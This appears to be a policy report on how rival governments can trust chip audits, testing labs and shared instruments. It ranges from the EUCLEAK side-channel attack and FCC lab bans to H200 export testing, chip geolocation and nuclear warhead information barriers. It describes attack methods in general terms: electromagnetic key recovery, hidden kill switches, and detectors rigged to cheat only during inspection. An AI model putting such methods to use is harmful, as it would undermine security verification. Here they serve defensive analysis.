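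EUCLEAK was a flaw in how Infineon chips produced digital signatures. The time one step took varied slightly with a secret number. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, placed a probe above a chip, recorded its electromagnetic emissions while it signed messages, and used the timing differences to recover the secret key. Recording took a few minutes and the later calculation about a day. With the key, an attacker could clone a YubiKey 5, a device people use to log in to their accounts. Roche worked for NinjaLab, a small French company, and found the flaw over about two years of intermittent work.

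If each of the 80 evaluations that missed the flaw had had an independent 10% chance of finding it, the probability that all would miss it would be 0.9⁸⁰, or about one in 4,600. Either the chance was far below 10% or, more plausibly, the evaluations were not independent. Most were for renewed or revised certificates covering related chips with the same software, and the German agency issued all but two of the certificates that Roche lists. Evaluators who had examined the software before had little reason to start again, so 80 such certificates may provide scarcely more assurance than one.

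Roche also depended on the labs that had missed the flaw. Infineon wrote a corrected version of its software and offered NinjaLab a chip to test. Roche declined because the correction would be hard to confirm without the source code, and he left the job to the certified labs, which could see the code. Labs with privileged access are better placed to confirm that a problem is fixed, though outsiders may have fresh ideas about where to look.

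Nobody has shown that either flaw was deliberate. But if expert labs with the source code can overlook an accident for 14 years, they could also overlook a backdoor designed to look like one. This is a concern for AI chips, which are much larger and whose makers are less used to opening their designs to evaluators. The evaluations may still have caught many other flaws before the chips went on sale, but outsiders wouldn't know because the labs' reports are confidential.

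### What a certificate claims

Certifiers reply to cases like these that a certificate never promised a product had no flaws. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Common Criteria* states that a certification is neither an endorsement nor a warranty. Patel likewise describes the claim as narrow. A certificate means that a lab examined a particular version of the product, in a particular configuration, against the requirements in its Security Target, and that a national agency reviewed the work.

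The reply is correct, and it answers some criticisms. A certificate can be true even if a feature outside the boundary of the Security Target, or the next version of the software, has serious vulnerabilities. When a maker issues a security update, the owner must either install it and leave the certified version or keep running code with a known weakness.

That defence is weaker for ROCA and EUCLEAK. The flaws were in key generation and message signing respectively, which are central purposes of a security chip and were covered by the evaluations. The evaluations were also meant to show resistance to highly skilled attackers. The certifiers can still say that the labs carried out the required tests, but a relying party has to ask how much those tests would reveal about the danger it is concerned about.

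Evaluations at the lower levels may reveal little. Patel explains that a typical American evaluation searches for weaknesses by looking up publicly known flaws that might apply to the product and testing for those, assuming an attacker with limited time and ordinary equipment. A state that could alter the design of an AI chip is a very different opponent, and its backdoor would not be among the publicly known flaws.

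Even the ordinary tests vary in quality. Evaluators can test how a device answers a connection more easily than how it starts one, because they can start the connection themselves. Some safety features respond only to a failure that evaluators cannot cause from outside, so the maker supplies a modified version for the test. The certificate records a pass in each case, but a government that feared a kill switch would need to know which results came from the product on sale and which from a modified version.

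Janovsky and colleagues tried to measure whether stricter certification goes with better security. They used software to match thousands of Common Criteria certificates to a public database of vulnerabilities. A product's assurance level was almost unrelated to its number of known vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.02, where −1 would mean that higher levels always went with fewer). Products with higher levels did tend to have less severe vulnerabilities (a correlation of −0.28). This is only weak evidence about the effect of certification, because many of the products at the highest levels are smart cards, which are simple and which few outsiders can examine. The database also leaves out flaws that nobody has found.

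The same study looked at 25 updates to certified products that had known vulnerabilities. One, issued three years after certification, fixed three flaws that were public before the product was certified. In several others, a flaw was said to fall outside the certified boundary, but the reasoning was in a document that outsiders could not read. Janovsky and colleagues recommend publishing those documents and automating some of the labs' tests so that others can repeat them. For rival countries, repeatable tests would matter more than recognition by more agencies.

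### Recognition of AI evaluations

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, some high-risk AI systems for the European market need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to check them. Under Article 39, which has applied since 2 August 2025, an organisation in a country outside the EU may do this work if its country has an agreement with the Union and the organisation meets the requirements for European bodies or an equivalent standard.

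The rule will have a limited effect at first. The Act lets the makers of most high-risk systems assess their own products, and requires outside assessment mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as medical devices. The obligations that the bodies would check were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying most of them until December 2027 at the latest. The EU has agreements on product testing with countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan, but not with China. The rule also covers only AI systems, so it would not apply to a lab that examines the chips they run on.

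Accredited bodies already certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. Agreements between accreditation bodies help these certificates be accepted abroad. The certificates are evidence that a company has procedures for dealing with risk, but not of what a model can do or how many chips trained it.

No government appears to have formally agreed to accept another's evaluations of AI models in place of its own, although national AI institutes have tested some models together. Governments also do not yet have shared methods for evaluating AI models or for finding a hidden function in an AI chip, whereas members of older arrangements did have shared methods for what they tested. The OECD wrote methods for testing chemicals before its members promised to accept one another's data, and the CCRA's members had a common standard for evaluating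 products.

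## What happens to test results and inspections between rivals?

American shops still sell large numbers of devices made in China, but American regulators have stopped accepting test results from some Chinese labs and have voted to stop accepting them from the rest. In January 2026 the US government opened the way for sales of H200-class AI chips to China, on condition that an American lab tested each shipment. Once controlled goods are in China, American officials can inspect them only on visits that the Chinese government arranges.

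### Chinese labs and American radio rules

A phone or router needs approval from the FCC before anyone can sell it in the United States. A lab measures the device's radio emissions, and a certification body reviews the lab's report and grants the approval. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2026), an order of 30 April, counts 603 recognised labs and 39 certification bodies. The certification bodies must be in the United States or in a country that has a mutual recognition agreement with it. The same rule applied to labs until 2014, when the FCC opened the programme to accredited labs elsewhere. China has no such agreement, but its labs came to do most of the testing.

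In May 2025 the FCC barred labs controlled by what it calls prohibited entities. The FCC's *Promoting the Integrity and Security of Telecommunications Certification Bodies, Measurement Facilities* (2025) draws these entities from existing US government lists, among them the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries, which includes China. A lab is disqualified if a prohibited entity holds at least 10% of it or has the power to decide important matters for it, even if the entity never uses that power.

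The rule took effect in September 2025. The FCC immediately began proceedings against seven labs and said that the recognition of four others had expired and would not be renewed (FCC news release, 2025). In October it issued formal orders against five of the seven, listed in Cooley's *FCC Acts in Campaign Against ‘Bad’ Equipment Test Labs* (2025), and in February 2026 it withdrew recognition from six labs. By the end of April the FCC counted 23 excluded labs, though the true figure may be slightly lower because the list in its order names one company twice and another passage gives a total of 21.

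### The labs' replies

One of the six was a joint venture in Ningbo between the German testing group TÜV Rheinland and a Chinese state-owned company, which held 49%. The lab argued that the German side controlled it and asked for an exception where the state-owned shareholder "does not and cannot exercise any actual control". It also asked the FCC to name any specific security risk so that the lab could address it.

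The FCC's *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026) rejected this, mainly because 49% is more than 10%. It also considered how the company was run. The state-owned shareholder appointed two of the five directors, and some decisions needed the board's unanimous approval. The lab described these as exceptional matters such as insolvency, but the FCC pointed out that the company's own articles also included its internal organisation and the powers of its managers. The Chinese shareholder could therefore block some decisions about how the lab was run, though this is not evidence that it could dictate a test result.

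CTTL, a Beijing lab, had a weaker case on ownership, since it acknowledged belonging to a research institute under China's industry ministry. It objected to the rule itself, calling the action political and "unsupported by any evidence relating to quality or technical competence". The order against it, also titled *Order Withdrawing Recognition as an Accredited Test Laboratory* (2026), does not dispute the lab's record but says the FCC had already settled the policy question when it adopted the rule. CVC Testing, another excluded lab, told the FCC (2025) that it worked independently of its state-owned affiliate. A Chongqing lab said that a state-owned lab that met international standards posed no threat, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Chinese Testing Labs Oppose FCC Decertification* (2025).

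Neither the Ningbo nor the Beijing order alleges a false measurement. Both reject only tests performed after 12 February 2026, not earlier ones. The Beijing lab had contributed to thousands of approvals, which the FCC would have had good reason to reopen if it had thought the lab was falsifying results.

An ownership rule can still be sensible. A good record is weak evidence that a lab has not been captured, because a captured lab may need to lie only once. Accreditation does not help much either, since the FCC notes that the bodies granting it do not consider national security or the FCC's other concerns about trustworthiness. A regulator can at least check ownership from documents.

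But ownership is a poor guide to ordinary dishonesty. The Dongguan lab that admitted reusing test data is not on the FCC's list of state-controlled labs, so the ownership rule had not excluded it. The rule also excluded labs that the FCC had not accused of any errors.

### The April vote and the October vote

On 30 April 2026 the FCC adopted several smaller measures and asked for comments on a much larger proposal to stop recognising labs in any country that has no reciprocal agreement with the United States. This can be a mutual recognition agreement or a trade deal in which each side promises to treat the other's testing bodies no worse than its own.

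| Measure | Outcome on 30 April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Faster review of new types of device if a lab in the US or a reciprocal country tested them | Adopted |
| Labs and certification bodies must report how many staff do the work, and where | Adopted |
| New procedures for retesting products already on sale | Adopted, with details left to FCC staff |
| No recognition for labs in countries without a reciprocal agreement | Proposed |
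| An extra fee, perhaps $20,000, or a longer wait for devices tested in those countries | Raised for comment |
| Certification bodies may not review tests by a lab with the same owner | Not adopted, but left open |

The FCC adopted the main proposal on 29 October, by a unanimous vote according to *FCC Votes to Block Chinese Labs from Testing U.S. Equipment* (Neenan, 2026). The ban covers certification bodies as well as labs and is due to take effect in December 2028, according to *FCC votes to ban all Chinese labs from testing US electronics* (The Express Tribune, 2026). That timing roughly matches the two-year phase-out the FCC suggested in April. Until then, privately owned Chinese labs can continue if they meet the other rules.

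The October ban affects far more testing than the ownership rule did. FCC chairman Brendan Carr said that labs in China tested 82% of devices in 2025, while labs in the United States tested about 4%. The 82% includes work by labs the FCC had already excluded or was about to exclude, so the share that still has to move is smaller. Even so, American labs would have to grow many times over, or labs in reciprocal countries would have to take most of the work. *US FCC vote to bar Chinese testing labs amounts to non-market tactic* (Chi, 2026), an article in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who expect higher costs and disruption to supply chains.

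A relying party learns even less about a particular lab from the reciprocity rule than from the ownership rule. The United States has recently signed trade deals with Cambodia and Bangladesh, among others, and the FCC's April order calls labs in countries with such deals "Trusted Test Labs". A private lab in Cambodia could therefore qualify, while a lab in Shenzhen with the same owner, equipment and methods could not.

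The FCC's better argument is that it needs to be able to make labs answer its questions. It can compel labs in the United States to do so, and it argues that reciprocal agreements bind labs abroad in a similar way. It says companies in countries without such agreements have used the slow international procedure for serving legal papers to avoid penalties. This is a reasonable concern about enforcement, but it applies equally to honest and dishonest labs.

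China's market regulator objected that the FCC's measures broke a World Trade Organization (WTO) rule against discrimination. The FCC answered that the provisions China cited do not cover accreditation requirements for testing bodies. Carr also complains of discrimination, saying that China denies American labs equal treatment. Each government wants the other to accept its labs, but neither has offered to accept the other's first.

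### Would retesting have been enough?

Some companies and trade groups urged the FCC to check labs' work more closely rather than ban labs by country. SGS North America, part of the Swiss testing group SGS, wanted the FCC to choose which approved products to audit. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents electronics companies, wanted it to focus on testing and on checks after products went on sale. Certification bodies already have to retest a sample of the products they approve, and the FCC's order discusses a rate of 5% a year.

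This argument is strong for radio emissions, because anyone can buy a phone in a shop and measure its emissions again. The FCC could therefore detect false results without trusting the original lab. The engineering colleges in Gujarat made auditors more honest in much the same way, by repeating 20% of their readings.

But retesting would not settle the whole dispute, which is partly about what labs learn from their work. Carr's worries include the theft of intellectual property, since labs receive new products months before they reach the market. A lab could measure every device correctly and still pass the designs to a competitor. The Justice Department had also warned the FCC about this risk.

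Both problems would be worse for a lab that examined AI chips. To look for a backdoor, the lab might need the full design, which is worth far more than an early look at a phone. A second lab also could not check the finding in an afternoon. If the FCC would not accept Chinese labs for radio tests, the US government seems unlikely to accept one for chip audits, and the Chinese government would have equally good reasons to refuse an American lab.

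### An American test for chips bound for China

The US government faced this choice as an exporter in January 2026, when it relaxed its controls on the H200 chip. Until then, it had presumed it would refuse licences to sell such chips to China. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security instead decides each application individually. One condition is that an outside lab reviews every shipment before it leaves the United States.

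The rule sets two limits. A chip's memory bandwidth, the rate at which it can exchange data with its memory, must be below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Its total processing performance (trillions of operations per second times the length of the numbers in bits) must be below 21,000. By Nvidia's published specifications, an H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, which gives:

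1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

Its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second, so it passes both tests comfortably. The rule's other example, AMD's MI325X, has a processing performance of about 20,900, just below that limit.

The lab must confirm that the exporter has described the chips accurately. It must check the two figures above, as well as the speed of the chip's connections to other chips and the amount of memory in the package. None of the four may exceed what the exporter stated in its application. The lab can test a representative sample instead of every chip. According to the rule's explanatory text, the lab chooses the sample, which makes it harder for an exporter to supply a few specially prepared chips.

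A benchmark alone cannot confirm that a chip is no faster than stated, because a setting may be limiting its speed. The lab would also have to examine the circuits or obtain design information from the maker. The rule requires the lab to have the necessary expertise but doesn't specify a method. The problem matters little for an ordinary H200, whose full speed is already within the limits. It would matter more if a maker slowed a faster chip to qualify. The rule does require exporters to explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch.

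### How the rule defines independence

The lab may not own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or any other party to the sale, or benefit from the export beyond its testing fee. It must have its headquarters in the United States and do the testing there, and no company based in China, Macau or certain other countries may control it.

These conditions deal with ownership, but the exporter still picks the lab and passes its certificate on to the government. The rule does not specify who pays, though presumably the exporter does. This arrangement is close to the old system in Gujarat. A lab that found too many H200s over the limit might lose Nvidia's business to a more lenient one.

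The government has some protection against this. The bureau says it will routinely check parts of what exporters certify, and it can disqualify a lab "at any time and for any reason". But the rule doesn't set a rate for repeat tests or require the lab to be accredited. The bureau also says outside labs provide "unbiased assessments" because they have no ties to manufacturers, but a fee from the manufacturer is a tie, though a smaller one than a shareholding.

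The rule gives no reason for requiring an American lab. The US government can investigate and punish a lab on its own territory much more easily than one abroad, and it would be odd to let a Chinese-controlled lab certify that chips were weak enough to sell to China. There may also be a financial reason. The day before the rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25% tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. H200s are made in Taiwan, so sending them to the United States for testing exposes them to the tariff.

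### Whom can the certificate convince?

The certificate gives Washington reason to believe that a shipment contains chips of the permitted speed. Washington has legal power over the lab, can repeat the tests before the chips leave, and does not have to trust anyone in China.

Beijing learns almost nothing from it about the danger raised in the H20 dispute. The rule does not mention backdoors. A lab that measures speed and memory would issue the same certificate for a chip with a hidden kill switch as for a chip without one. In the terms of the earlier calculation, the finding has a weight of 1, so a Chinese official who began with a 30% suspicion would still be at 30% after reading it, even if the official trusted the lab completely.

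The chips' route could add to Chinese buyers' distrust. Each shipment has to pass through the United States, where an American company handles some of the chips before they go on to China. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, and published in 2014 described American intelligence staff intercepting network equipment in transit and installing surveillance devices in it. A Chinese buyer aware of this might prefer chips shipped directly from Taiwan.

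Chinese buyers can check the speed themselves once the chips arrive, so they hardly need a certificate for that. They would need help finding hidden functions, which the American lab does not look for. One lab could in principle test for both, but Beijing would want a say in choosing it, and the rule gives the buyer's government no role.

Outsiders can't easily tell how much testing has taken place, because the certificates go to the exporter and the bureau, and the rule does not require either to publish them. China's response has been mixed. In January 2026, press reports citing unnamed sources said Chinese customs officers had been told to keep H200s out, then about two weeks later said Beijing had approved a first batch. By mid-November, Nvidia's sales had stopped. Beijing has also been promoting domestic chips, so its reluctance doesn't clearly show that a better test would have led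 it to buy more H200s.

### Visits to Chinese buyers

The lab's certificate covers the chips as they leave the United States. Afterwards, the licence also requires the buyer to keep military users away from the chips, screen customers who rent them remotely and protect the building, but an American lab cannot check any of this.

For other controlled goods, the Commerce Department relies on end-use visits, in which an American official goes to the buyer's premises to check whether the goods are there and being used as promised. In China, the official has no right of entry. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, the department sends its requests to China's Ministry of Commerce, which arranges the visits and accompanies the officials.

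The ministry's involvement gives the buyer notice. That matters less for a large machine bolted to a factory floor than for AI chips, which a buyer could borrow from another company for the day. To make this harder, the visitor could arrive with a random list of serial numbers and ask to see those chips. If the buyer had diverted 10% of a large shipment, a list of 29 numbers would include at least one missing chip 95% of the time:

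1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.95

Unlike delayering, this destroys nothing, but it assumes that the serial numbers are genuine. Someone who had sold the real chips could put their labels on cheaper ones, so the visitor would also need to authenticate each selected chip, for example through its secret key.

A visiting official may also find the chips in the right racks but still be unable to see who used them the previous week, which is the important question. The buyer's records might show this, but the official would then be relying on the buyer.

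In October 2022 the US Commerce Department set deadlines for inspection visits that foreign governments delay. If a government prevents a visit for 60 days after a request, the department can begin putting the company on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder for the company to buy. After another 60 days without a successful visit, the department can begin moving the company to the Entity List, and exporters generally need a licence to supply companies on that list. The company can be listed even if it was willing to be inspected and only its government refused.

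That may be unfair to the company, but it gives Chinese businesses a reason to press their own ministry for a visit. The threat seems to have had some effect. In December 2022 the department removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from the Unverified List after completing checks, and in August 2023 it removed 27 more, shortly before the American commerce secretary visited Beijing. Relations between the two governments were improving slightly by then, so the threat may not be the only reason for the removals.

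Under the policy, the department also does not have to decide why a government refused. The goods might have gone to the army, officials might have resented foreign inspectors, or pandemic rules might have closed the city. In each case, the department treats the missing finding as grounds for caution and leaves the other side to supply it. A hardware audit agreement could contain a similar deadline, although between equals each government could use it against the other.

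### Watching chips from a distance

The Commerce Department has only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad, which limits how many visits it can make. A live video call would be cheaper because it saves a journey. The buyer would carry a camera through the data centre while an American official picked racks and serial numbers at random. But the buyer would control the camera and could show a different building, and the official could not reach behind a panel or take a chip away. Video would probably work better between visits than in place of them.

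The Chip Security Act, the bill in Congress that Foster discussed with Nvidia, would rely partly on the chips to report where they are. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had developed optional software that data centre operators could use to monitor their chips, including their location. One way to check location is to time a reply. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, and no signal can travel faster. The signal has to go there and back, so if the reply takes *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most 150 × *t* kilometres away.

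If a computer in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 750 kilometres, which rules out China. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer. A slow reply might mean that the chip was smuggled or only that the network is congested.

This method works better for a chip that is supposed to stay out of China than for one licensed for use there. Showing that an H200 was in a particular Shanghai data centre and not at a military site across the city would require timing accurate to a small fraction of a millisecond and a trusted computer nearby, which Beijing would have to allow. The method also depends on nobody copying the chip's key, because someone could use a copy to answer from Singapore while the chip was somewhere else.

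Location checks would also revive the H20 dispute, since Beijing summoned Nvidia partly over American proposals for such tracking. The checks could make Washington more confident about exports but Beijing less willing to accept them, unless an agreement let China examine how the tracking worked.

### An inspection system with its own arbitrators

Governments have accepted foreign inspection of their exports on more equal terms in ordinary trade. Some developing countries hire private companies to check the quantity, quality and price of imports before they leave the exporting country. They have used these inspections to catch importers who misstate prices to avoid customs duty or move money abroad. Exporters complained about delays, leaks of commercial information and arbitrary decisions on price. The WTO's Agreement on Preshipment Inspection, in force since 1995, sets rules for the inspectors.

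The inspection company has to tell exporters what it will check, protect their confidential information and avoid conflicts of interest. After finishing an inspection and receiving the final documents, it has five working days either to issue a clean report or to explain in writing why it will not.

An exporter that disagrees can appeal to the inspection company and then to an independent body. Organisations representing exporters and inspection companies set up this body together under the WTO. Disputes normally go to three people. The exporter chooses one from a list nominated by exporters' representatives, the inspection company chooses one from its own industry's list, and the independent body appoints a trade expert as chair. They decide by majority within eight working days of the request, and the decision binds both sides.

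In preshipment inspection, the importing country's government picks the inspector, who works on the exporter's territory, and the exporter can challenge the result before people it helped to choose. The H200 rule almost reverses this arrangement, since the exporting country's government decides which labs qualify and the importing country has no inspector and no way to appeal. A version closer to the WTO model would let Beijing appoint a company to examine a sample of H200s before shipment and give Nvidia a quick appeal if it disputed the finding.

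Washington would object to giving a company appointed by Beijing access to chip designs. Invoices and comparable sales can usually settle a dispute about price, but a panel of three trade experts would be unable to decide in eight days whether an unexplained circuit was a backdoor. The panels could settle narrower disputes, such as whether the lab had followed the agreed method or had to hand over its images. Exporters have rarely used the WTO procedure, and since 2017 another WTO agreement has barred members from requiring these inspections for customs valuation, which was one of their main purposes.

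## How can both sides trust the same measuring instrument?

An American lab that tests H200s before export uses its own equipment, so the US government has little reason to suspect the readings. An inspector at another country's military site has less assurance, because the host will want to examine any instrument before it is used near secret information. Specialists in nuclear arms control have worked on this problem since the late 1980s.

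Treaties between Washington and Moscow have mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which inspectors can count. Under a treaty that limited the warheads themselves, inspectors would have to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement was a real warhead and not a dummy. All nuclear weapons contain radioactive material, so a radiation detector can help tell the two apart. But a detailed measurement would also reveal the amount and arrangement of the warhead's plutonium or uranium, which nuclear states keep secret.

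The inspector therefore fears that the host has rigged the instrument to accept a dummy weapon as real, and the host fears that the inspector has rigged it to leak secrets. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines authentication as the process by which the inspector gains confidence that the instrument works as intended and that nobody has tampered with it. Certification is the process by which the host gains confidence that the instrument is safe to use near weapons and does not store or transmit secrets. Certification in this sense is different from Common Criteria product certification.

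### The last person to open the box

Experts have to open an instrument to authenticate or certify it thoroughly, and anyone who can open it can also alter it. If the host's experts have it last, the inspector cannot be sure what they changed, and vice versa.

New START, the US-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, mostly settled this question in the host's favour. Vavrek and colleagues explain that inspectors who brought their own radiation equipment had to send it, or copies of it, 30 days ahead. The host could then spend eight hours examining and partly dismantling the equipment with the inspectors present, and it stored the equipment between visits. Both sides could accept this because the detectors only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors authenticated the detectors mostly by checking that they responded to a test source, which a detector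 with a hidden cheating mode could also have done.

The problem gets worse once the instrument has measured a real warhead, because it may then contain secret data. The host will not want the inspector to take it away, but the inspector may need to take it apart to believe the result. Kütt and Glaser (2019) wrote in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* that thirty years of research had produced no system that satisfied both sides at once.

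### Showing only yes or no

The usual way to protect the host's secrets is an information barrier, a closed system that takes detailed readings but displays only a simple result, such as a green or red light. The system may check agreed attributes, such as whether the object contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. Or it may compare the object's radiation with a template, a record taken from a warhead that both sides accept as genuine, perhaps because the inspector picked it at random from a deployed missile. According to Yan and Glaser in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*, specialists generally consider templates harder to fool, but the stored template is itself secret and needs protecting.

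An information barrier leaves the inspector with very little to check. Unlike a chip lab, which can share its raw images, a host with warheads cannot share the raw readings. In an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, Glaser recalls Russian inspectors who visited the United States in the early 2000s and were shown a detector whose green light came on to confirm that weapon components were real. One of them said the light proved only that the Americans had a green light and a battery.

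Early information barriers relied on complicated electronics. The one that American scientists showed Russian officials at Los Alamos in August 2000 checked six attributes of plutonium and needed five computers. A successor ran a version of Windows XP. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inspector would have to authenticate all of this, which shifts the problem from verifying the warhead to verifying the barrier.

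### Seals, repeat tests and spare copies

A seal can show whether someone has opened an instrument while it was out of the owner's sight. One American barrier was housed in a sealed box with a tag of reflective particles across a weld. The tag identified the box and would show damage if anyone broke in. But Vavrek and colleagues assume that a host government could defeat most seals, locks and passwords without detection, and the FSB's success in opening the Sochi sample bottles suggests that this is realistic. *Security Theater in Future Arms Control Regimes* (2020), by specialists who look for weaknesses in security products, warns that future treaties are likely to include measures that look protective but would do little to stop a determined cheat.

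Vavrek and colleagues propose a test that doesn't depend on seals. Before handing over a detector, the inspector runs it through a secret random sequence of settings, such as voltage and measuring time, next to a known radioactive source. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the sequence. Radioactive decay is random, so the two sets of readings never match exactly, but a statistical test can show whether they differ by more than chance would explain.

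To try this out, the researchers played the part of a dishonest host. One of their attacks made the detector count a random 10% of gamma rays twice, but only during inspection hours. A host could then remove a tenth of the radioactive material from a warhead and still produce almost the expected reading. The test detected this attack and one other kind. It could miss cheating code triggered by a signal outside the sequence, and it doesn't reassure the host about leaks.

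The parties can also start with several identical instruments, use one and take another apart. This protects the secret data, because the experts dismantle a unit that has never measured a warhead. The experts must choose this unit at random after the supplier has handed over all the units, so that the supplier cannot prepare a clean one for them.

Kowitt and colleagues describe a version in which the inspector supplies *n* copies, and the host destroys all but two in the course of examining them. The remaining two are interchangeable during the inspection. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs of survivors. If the inspector has rigged two copies, only one of those pairs consists of both rigged copies, so the chance that they both escape is:

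p = 2 / [n(n − 1)]

The chance that two rigged copies both survive is 2.2% with ten copies and just under 1% with 15. Kowitt and colleagues treat this as the limit on undetected cheating, which is appropriate if the cheat needs both survivors, for instance because the parties would notice if the two instruments gave different results. But the limit is too optimistic if one rigged copy is enough, as it could be for a hidden transmitter. A single rigged copy survives with probability 2/*n*, which is 20% for ten copies, and the host would need more than 200 copies to bring that below 1%.

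Random selection only catches alterations that the examiners can recognise. If every copy contains the same processor with a Trojan that the host's methods cannot detect, the host can destroy eight of the ten copies while examining them and find nothing wrong. Random selection also cannot catch tampering that happens afterwards. This version protects only the host, so the inspector also needs to choose at random from instruments that the host has handled.

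The parties can buy ordinary components without telling the seller what they are for, which makes it harder for anyone to rig every copy. The American team that used Windows XP did this between 2005 and 2008 and also selected parts at random, so a hostile manufacturer would have had to alter a whole product line to be sure of reaching the treaty equipment. But blind buying does not protect against an accidental flaw in the product that one side knows about.

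### Three trials

In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union avoided having to share an instrument by each bringing its own equipment to measure the same two nuclear explosions. They had signed a treaty in 1974 to limit the size of underground nuclear tests, but disagreement over how to verify it held up ratification, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. Scientists from both countries therefore measured an American explosion in Nevada in August and a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September.

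Washington wanted the Soviets to accept a method called CORRTEX, which measures how quickly the shock wave crushes a cable buried near the explosion. On the day of the second test, the White House said that the experiments had shown the method to be effective and not intrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). The statement came too early to reflect a full analysis of that day's data, so it is better evidence of the American negotiating position than of the method's accuracy. *Lab-to-Lab*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reports that the experiment helped produce an agreement and that the treaty came into force in 1990.

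Two governments that want to know how fast a chip is could each run their own benchmark on the same device and compare readings. This works when the host is willing to reveal the quantity being measured. It is much less suitable for checking a warhead's design, or for a search for backdoors that requires the designer's files.

In the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) studied how the agency could verify plutonium from dismantled warheads. The IAEA checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Because the host wanted to hide details of the plutonium, Russian scientists, with American support, designed an information barrier that checked whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether its mix of isotopes was typical of weapons.

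The initiative ended before the barrier was ready. Shea, who headed the IAEA's office for the project, blames new governments in both countries, which chose to "call it a success, and walk away". VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* reports that Shea also listed the authentication of instruments among the unresolved issues. The project did leave a model legal agreement, which Shea and Rockwood say in *Nuclear Disarmament* could still serve as a basis for future ones.

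American and Russian scientists later finished the barrier and demonstrated it at Sarov, a Russian weapons centre, in June 2009. They used several kilograms of plutonium with known properties and ran the system both in its secure mode and in an open mode that let the audience see more than the final result. The demonstration was good evidence that the barrier could measure correctly, but weaker evidence that it would report correctly on a secret object, because a rigged system could work correctly whenever it was in open mode.

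Britain and Norway tried designing an information barrier together from the start. Their initiative, launched in 2007, was the first such project between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. The UK government explained that they used cobalt-60, a radioactive metal, in place of weapon material so that both teams could discuss every technical problem freely. In June 2009 they tested two jointly designed prototypes at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear state and Britain the inspector (UK government, 2010).

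Britain and Norway swapped roles for an exercise in 2010. The host insisted on supplying and operating the equipment, but agreed to random selection and to inspections to confirm the equipment was sound, according to a presentation by the UK government (2012). A later prototype measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, and the partners published its software and circuit diagrams. The project showed that a state without nuclear weapons can help design a barrier and learn how it works. However, the two countries are NATO allies and measuring the cobalt could reveal no secrets, so neither had much reason to attack the other's work.

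### Computers older than the treaty

Kütt and Glaser proposed using 1970s electronics. Their barrier runs on an Apple IIe home computer with a 6502 processor, which has 4,237 transistors. They argue that such a primitive machine leaves little room for hidden software. They also think it implausible that someone in the 1970s planted a flaw in the processor that could defeat an inspection system nobody had yet designed, and that no one has noticed it since.

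Hobbyists have photographed the 6502 processor's circuits, worked out its complete design and built a replica from individual transistors. "Scientists can literally check every transistor in the circuit," Kütt said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). The whole inspection program is about 4,000 bytes long.

The Apple sorts gamma rays into 12 bands by energy and compares the number in each band, *M*, with the number in the template, *T*. For each band it squares the difference and divides by *T*, then adds up the results:

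χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T

An object passes if the total is below an agreed threshold. Kütt and Glaser used a cobalt-60 source as the genuine item and added a weak caesium source to it to make the fake. They measured each item 150 times, and the totals for the two were clearly separate. At the count rate they expect in a real inspection, one measurement would take two to three minutes.

The processor's age is good evidence about its original design, but not about the particular chip in the machine. Manufacturers still make the 6502, so a government could order an altered version today. Kütt and Glaser suggest X-raying chips or confirming their age. X-raying should be feasible even with ordinary lab equipment, because chips of the 6502's generation have features about 8 micrometres wide. The inspector would also have to check the software and the other parts, such as the converter that turns the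 detector's signals into numbers.

Kowitt and colleagues object that even a vintage computer has stored software, which someone must authenticate. They built a barrier with no software or programmable parts. It has about 500 simple components, such as resistors and single transistors, which are large enough for either side to X-ray or test one by one. Only 15 of them carry the detector's raw signals, so the host can concentrate on those.

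The instrument sends pulses of neutrons through an object and records when they arrive. Uranium-235, the main ingredient of highly enriched uranium, absorbs neutrons of certain speeds, so fewer arrive at certain times. The circuit counts only the neutrons that arrive in one of these time windows and in a second window for comparison, and displays each total on a row of lights. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam prevents the inspector from working out the object's contents from the totals. In the trial, the ratio of the two count rates was 0.372 for highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. The difference was about six times its margin of error.

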